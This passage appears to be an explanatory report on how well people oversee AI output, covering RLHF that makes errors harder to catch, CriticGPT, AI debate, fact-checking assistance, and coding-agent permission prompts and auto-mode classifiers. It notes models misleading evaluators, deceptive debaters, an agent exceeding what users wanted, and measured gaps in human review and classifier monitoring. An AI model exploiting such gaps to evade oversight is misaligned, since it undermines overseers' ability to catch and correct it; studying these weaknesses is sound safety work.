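The last two rows include only the puzzles on which people consulted the AI. Unlimited time made people much better at solving a puzzle alone, but it didn't ensure that they checked the AI's answers, and they were no better at rejecting wrong ones. With unlimited time, people who consulted the AI on at least two puzzles did solve more of the puzzles it got wrong, but the share rose only from 12.1% to 20.4%.

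Shaw and Nave ran another experiment with 450 people and no time limit. They gave one group $0.20 and a lottery entry for each right answer, and told them after every puzzle whether they had been right. This group rejected 42.3% of the AI's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% in the control group, and followed the AI's right answers slightly more often. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, which also taught people that the AI made mistakes.

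These participants were solving puzzles with optional help, whereas Wen and colleagues' evaluators were judging an AI's work. Someone whose job is to find errors might use extra time better. Checking a program also takes longer than checking a short puzzle, so extending a limit from 10 minutes to an hour could matter more than removing a 30-second limit.

The timing of the AI's answer may also matter. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) compared decisions with and without time pressure. In both conditions, people who saw the AI's advice first were quicker and overrelied on it more often than those who saw it after making their own decision. Because the differences were small, the paper reports only limited evidence on how time pressure changed the use of AI. The University of Chicago describes a similar result from a 2026 experiment on critical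 thinking. People who had AI from the start of a writing task seemed not to think further about the argument even when they had enough time, and they went back to the source documents less often.

*Human Reliance on AI Recommendations Under Time Constraints and Varying Financial Incentives*, a trial registered to run from September 30 to October 7, 2026, was designed to vary pay across three levels while people worked under a time limit. The AI's recommendations were right two-thirds of the time. A trial like this could help separate the effects of pay and feedback.

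### Whether the result holds for newer models

Llama 2 and DeepSeek-Coder date from 2023, and the versions in the study were small even then. A more capable model can raise its reward by being right more often, as Llama 3.1 did when it could read the whole story. But its remaining errors may be the hardest for people to find, so a lower error rate does not mean that people catch a larger share of them.

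More recent studies suggest that people still struggle to catch wrong answers. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) showed people AI answers that they had no way to verify, so more time would have been little use. They were more likely to accept an answer, right or wrong, when they also saw the model's reasoning or an explanation written afterwards.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) placed errors in models' reasoning and asked people to find them. People noticed contradictions and invented facts far more readily than missing steps. Those who agreed with the model's conclusion were less likely to notice errors and more likely to trust it. This is a correlation, and missing an error could itself lead someone to agree. But if agreement reduces scrutiny, evaluators will be more likely to miss errors in answers that seem right.

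None of these studies compares people's verdicts on the same model before and after RLHF, so they cannot show whether training still makes errors harder to catch. To find out, researchers would need a current model trained with access to all the relevant information. They would also need to randomly assign evaluators different amounts of checking time and record whether each evaluator opened the source or ran the code.

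## Reviewing AI work with assistance and approving agents' actions

After Wen and colleagues trained their models with RLHF, evaluators with a few minutes per item accepted more wrong outputs. One response is to have another AI system help reviewers. It can save them effort by pointing to a suspicious line in a program, or give them knowledge by explaining how an unfamiliar library works, but they still have to decide whether it is right.

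### CriticGPT

OpenAI tested this kind of help with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reads a question and an answer and writes comments on the answer's faults. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, needed programs with known errors, so they paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. The contractors described each bug as if they had found it in a code review. They also checked that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI did not strictly enforce this check, but the requirement made the bugs noticeably harder to find.

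The human reviewers were contractors who label ChatGPT's training data. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and look things up, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. Contractors then compared four reviews of the same program without knowing who or what had written each one. They rated whether each review found the known bug, whether it missed other serious problems, and whether it contained trivial complaints or invented bugs.

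| Reviewer | Coverage of serious problems | Invented bugs and trivial complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Person alone | Lowest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | Higher | Most |
| Person with CriticGPT | About the same as CriticGPT alone | In between |

CriticGPT alone also caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than people did, and contractors preferred its reviews of this code to human ones more than 80% of the time. The gap was smaller for bugs that ChatGPT had made by itself. For these, contractors preferred CriticGPT's reviews to those of unassisted people 63% of the time, and preferred assisted people's reviews to those of unassisted people 60% of the time. This second test favours people, because human labellers had already noticed every bug in it.

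Reviewers assisted by CriticGPT started with its comments already in the text box. They often deleted some of these comments, but less often added their own. Their job had changed from searching for bugs to judging existing comments, which explains why they removed false alarms but didn't cover more problems than CriticGPT did alone.

After reading the human reviews, McAleese and colleagues gave three reasons for people's poor results, in order of importance: people wrote shorter reviews, they had gaps in their knowledge, such as not knowing a particular library, and the bugs were difficult. If this ranking is right, CriticGPT mainly replaced the effort of continuing to look for bugs. But the ranking is an impression, and the first two reasons are hard to separate, because someone who doesn't know a library will also have less to write about it.

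The team then ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT training data that a first labeller had rated "flawless", most of which was not code. When CriticGPT flagged a problem, a second person read the critique and reviewed the answer. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, second labellers rated "flawless" answers that poorly only 6% of the time. CriticGPT had also picked out the suspicious answers, so the comparison doesn't show that its help made people four times as good at finding errors. Some of the 24% may also be mistakes. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) acknowledges that people sometimes mislabel an answer after reading about a bug that CriticGPT invented.

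Assistance made no significant difference on hard programming-contest problems. Contractors had 20 minutes to decide which of two solutions was correct, and could not run the code. The researchers had generated many attempts to find wrong solutions that were hard for people to spot. An early critic that wrote one short critique of each solution could not find the bugs in them either.

OpenAI's later code reviewer can search a whole project and run its code. It also reports fewer possible problems, since every false alarm uses up a programmer's attention. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale*, express the value of a comment as:

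P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm

Suppose a real bug would take an hour to deal with later if missed, checking a comment takes 10 minutes, and a false alarm wastes another 20. If p is the chance that a comment is correct, the reviewer should show it only when 60p − 10 − 20(1 − p) is above zero, which means p must exceed 37.5%.

At OpenAI, authors change their code after 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. An author can follow a bad comment or dismiss a good one, so this figure does not measure the comments' accuracy. Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk because teams could start to treat a review with no comments as a guarantee that the code is safe.

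### One adviser or two opposed ones

A reviewer may also lack the information needed to judge an answer. In a debate, two advisers who have that information argue for opposite answers, and the reviewer relies on each to expose the other's mistakes.

Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023), in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, tested this with hard questions from QuALITY, a set of reading questions that Wen and colleagues also used. The debaters could read the stories and show the judge short quotations that the software verified as genuine, but the judges could not read the stories themselves. In the comparison condition, a single adviser, or consultant, argued for one answer, which was wrong half the time. The 19 participants were mostly members of New York University's debate team or of the research team, and served as both judges and debaters.

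In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) replaced the human debaters with two copies of GPT-4-Turbo. The model wrote 16 versions of each argument, and the software kept the one that seemed most persuasive. The table gives the judges' accuracy in both studies.

| Study | Advisers | No adviser | One adviser | Two opposed advisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
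| Michael and colleagues | People | – | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | – | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 60% | 78% | 88% |

GPT-4 was a weak debater in the earlier study. It often repeated quotations it had already used, and judges gave it low ratings for responding to its opponent. It was also bad at deceiving judges, who were right more often when it argued for the wrong answer (87%) than for the right one (74%). Skilled human consultants who argued for the wrong answer fooled judges 40% of the time.

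Michael and colleagues paid judges by the hour whatever they decided, so there was no cash bonus for accuracy. Instead they ranked judges on a leaderboard by their average score:

score = log₂(p) − 0.05t

Here p is the final probability the judge gave to the correct answer, and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who is 90% sure of the right answer after two extra rounds scores −0.15 − 0.10 = −0.25. If the same judge were 90% sure of the wrong answer, the score would be −3.42. A judge who asks for no extra rounds and answers 50–50 scores −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates but −1.24 with a human consultant, so they would have scored better on average by ignoring the consultant and answering 50–50 immediately.

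Debates also took judges less time, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with 4.0 for consultancies. The percentages in the paper's error analysis imply 24 wrong verdicts in human debates. In nine, the judge missed a clear argument from the honest debater, and in six, the judge stopped too soon, after one round. Michael and colleagues suggest requiring an extra round or rewarding correct verdicts more. A second adviser therefore reduced how much judges needed to know, but they still had to pay attention.

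Khan and colleagues trained 30 people as judges and kept 21, based on how often they agreed with others and how well they explained their verdicts. The judges spent more than 1,000 hours in total on 6,476 judgements, an average of at least nine minutes each if those hours cover all of them. Transcripts had at most 900 words, which take about four minutes to read at 250 words a minute, so the judges had time to think about what they read. Letting them question the debaters did not improve accuracy.

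The software in this study also marked which quotations came from the story. Khan and colleagues point out that without these marks, a dishonest debater could invent a different plot. The result therefore depends on evidence that judges could trust without checking it themselves.

### Debates with judges who already have an opinion

Reviewers often already have opinions about the real subjects they judge. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) describes an experiment on claims about COVID-19. Judges' accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, but fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy. Among judges with mainstream views, accuracy fell from 65.5% to 52.6% when the consultant argued against their initial belief.

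*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) is the largest recent study, with 507 participants from Prolific. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debated little-known scientific and technological developments in three turns of up to 100 words each. They had no hidden text to quote from, so their advantage over the judges was general knowledge and skill. The researchers arranged for about half the judges to begin with a false belief about the general topic.

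Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after a debate, a statistically significant change, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% after a consultancy. The comparison favours debate somewhat, because the debate judges started below chance and would have risen to about 50% if they had all guessed again at random. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 judges, which would put the 95% interval for final accuracy at about 47% to 68%, so this group alone doesn't show that judges beat chance. Including the judges who read a debate before a group discussion brings accuracy to 61.3%, which is more convincing evidence that they do.

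Combining judges' verdicts helped more than having them discuss their verdicts. When Carro and colleagues grouped individual verdicts and weighted each vote by the judge's confidence, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. In the groups that held a discussion, accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after.

These gains are much smaller than the 28-point gap between Khan and colleagues' judges with no adviser and those with two. The judges in the later studies were not screened for skill, read shorter arguments and had no certified quotations, and many started with a false belief, so we can't tell which difference mattered most.

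### Automation bias

*Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that a single consultant can induce automation bias, which means accepting a machine's suggestion without checking it adequately. When a reviewer agrees with a correct suggestion, researchers can't tell from the agreement alone whether the reviewer checked it. To detect the bias, researchers need cases where the machine is wrong, and reviewers who judge the same cases without its help.

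In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind asked Prolific workers to judge whether sentences written by the AI model Gemini were factually accurate. An AI fact-checker could search the web, select quotations, explain its reasoning and give a verdict with a confidence level. Across all 1,918 sentences, the fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and individual workers were right 75.1% of the time.

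The main comparison used the 280 sentences on which the fact-checker was least confident. It was right on only 60.5% of these, fewer than people working without it. Separate groups of workers, averaging 72 people each, saw different parts of its output:

| What workers saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
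| Quotations, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Significantly below 61.5% |

Workers who saw the AI's verdict and reasoning followed them whether the AI was right or wrong, so the benefit when it was right largely disappeared when it was wrong. This happened even though the interface warned them in several places that the information could mislead. Showing the AI's low confidence next to its verdict did not prevent over-reliance either. Showing only quotations helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong, probably because workers had to draw their own conclusions.

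Low effort is one explanation for the bias, but following the AI can also be reasonable. The AI was more accurate than the workers on the full set of sentences, so workers who couldn't tell easy cases from hard ones would have done well to follow it. Following the AI fails when a company sends people only the cases on which its AI is unsure, which is when the company most needs an independent opinion.

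Giving workers two AI arguments, one for each verdict, neither misled nor helped them. Jain and colleagues suggest that workers may have ignored the arguments.

Assistance became less useful as the workers gained experience. In a later round with the same pool, unassisted accuracy on the full set had risen from 75.1% to 82.7%. Quotations no longer helped significantly on the hard sentences, and the full output with its confidence level made people significantly less accurate. The assistance had made up for a lack of skill, so it helped less once workers were more skilled. Practice might not explain the whole improvement in unassisted accuracy, because better workers may have been more likely to return.

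### Permission requests from coding agents

An AI agent carries out tasks by running commands and editing files, and reviewers often have to approve these actions before they happen. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, while its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports 97%.

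Anthropic takes the high approval rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex. The rate alone is weak evidence of this, because a careful reviewer can have the same rate as a careless one. Suppose 50 of 10,000 requested actions are harmful. A perfect reviewer who objected to nothing else would approve 99.5%. Of two reviewers who each approve 97%, one might reject all 50 harmful actions and 250 others that seem unnecessary, while the other rejects 300 at random and stops only one or two of the harmful ones.

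A better clue is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting a task, which means they clearly read some of what it shows them. But they may reject a plan because they want a different feature, so the figure doesn't measure how many dangerous commands they would notice.

Many users also turn off approval requests. As of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written rules that approve some shell commands automatically, and most of these rules were broad enough to allow nearly anything. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks disabled.

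Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes an Anthropic study of millions of interactions, in which experienced Claude Code users approved fewer individual steps but interrupted the agent more often. Full automatic approval rose from about 20% of sessions among new users to over 40% among those with at least 750 sessions, while interruptions rose from 5% of turns to about 9%. Experienced users may be sensibly shifting their attention from routine steps to signs of trouble. The difference could also arise because people who distrust the agent stop using it before their 750th session. Interrupting the agent also cannot prevent damage it has already done, such as deleted files.

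### Vigilance when errors are rare

People find it hard to stay alert for something that almost never happens. If 1 request in 200 is harmful and each takes 10 seconds to check, a reviewer does about 33 minutes of checking per harmful request. Nearly all of those checks end in an approval that the reviewer would also have given without checking.

Anthropic measured the effect with 1,053 paid professional testers, who used Claude Code in a test environment. They knew they were being evaluated but not why. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. If the tester approved it, nothing dangerous ran.

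Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected the planted command. Testers caught about 17% of commands planted early in a session and about 5% of those planted after 50 or more requests. This fits a decline in vigilance, but each tester saw only one planted command, so the comparison is between different people. Unless Anthropic randomly assigned when the command appeared, the testers who had already answered 50 requests may have been the ones who click fastest.

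The 13.6% may not apply to people working on their own projects. The testers had no data to lose, which would make them less careful than a developer working on a company's database, but they also knew they were under evaluation, which may have made them more careful. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in agents that work without interruptions. Even so, the commands were meant to be obvious, and nearly seven in eight testers approved them.

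### What gets through, and how to measure it

Suppose a reviewer is much better than these testers and notices 60% of harmful actions. If 1 action in 200 is harmful, then in 10,000 actions:

- harmful actions: 10,000 / 200 = 50
- stopped: 0.6 × 50 = 30
- approved by mistake: 50 − 30 = 20

At the testers' rate of 13.6%, about 43 would get through.

If a reviewer stops 30 of 50 harmful actions, the record shows those 30 but not the 20 the reviewer missed. A manager who sees 30 justified rejections can't tell whether there were 30 harmful actions, 50 or 300. Some missed actions may be discovered when something breaks, but others, such as leaking a password, may go unnoticed for a long time.

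Planted test cases solve this because the manager knows how many there are. If the manager adds 100 harmless imitations of dangerous actions and the reviewer catches 60, the detection rate is about 60%. Dividing the 30 real catches by 0.6 gives an estimated 50 harmful actions, of which 20 got through. With 100 tests, the 95% interval for the detection rate is about 50% to 70%, so the estimate of missed actions ranges from about 13 to 30. Chance variation in the number of real catches would widen that range further.

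Like golden questions, the planted cases must look like the real ones, and they must also be rare. Adding 100 to these 10,000 actions would raise the share that looks harmful from 1 in 200 to about 1 in 67. A reviewer who sees dangerous requests three times as often may become more alert, and the test would then overstate how well the reviewer does when no cases are planted. Planting only ten would disturb the work less, but the margin of error for one reviewer would be about 30 percentage points. Anthropic avoided this trade-off by planting one command for each of more than a thousand people, which gives a margin of about 2 points for the group but provides almost no information about any individual.

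A company could also keep planting cases to maintain attention. The higher detection rate would then be real for as long as the company kept planting them.

### Replacing most of the requests

Anthropic responded by no longer asking users to approve most actions. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced this setting in March, and it became the default on several of the company's subscription plans in August. In auto mode, Claude Code can freely read files and edit those inside the project, while a language model classifier judges riskier actions. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it. After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

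The classifier blocked 937 of the 1,053 commands planted in the experiment (89%). The testers rejected only six of the 116 it missed, so adding the human check would have raised the total to 943. People who are barely looking provide little protection even as a second check, because they mostly catch what the classifier also catches.

The classifier did worse on real incidents. In an earlier test, it missed 17% of 52 occasions on which Claude had gone beyond what an Anthropic employee wanted. With so few cases, the 95% interval runs from roughly 9% to 30%. The sample also includes only incidents that an employee had refused or that someone flagged later, so it leaves out problems nobody noticed. Anthropic says auto mode is no substitute for careful human review when the stakes are high, and that it may be a step backwards for someone who actually checks every action.

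People could also review only the actions flagged by the first of the classifier's two stages. This stage is a quick filter that flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of harmful ones. Anthropic sends the flagged actions to a slower AI check, which reduces false alarms to 0.4% but lets more harmful actions through. Of the 10,000 actions in the example, the filter would flag about 47 of the 50 harmful ones and 846 harmless ones. A person reviewing the flagged actions in place of the AI check would see about 893 actions instead of 10,000, and about 1 in 19 would be harmful instead of 1 in 200.

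At a detection rate of 60%, the reviewer would stop 28 harmful actions, slightly fewer than the 30 stopped by checking everything. A rate above 64% would stop more than 30. The reviewer would see less than a tenth as many requests, each more likely to matter, so that improvement seems achievable, but only a test with planted cases could confirm it.
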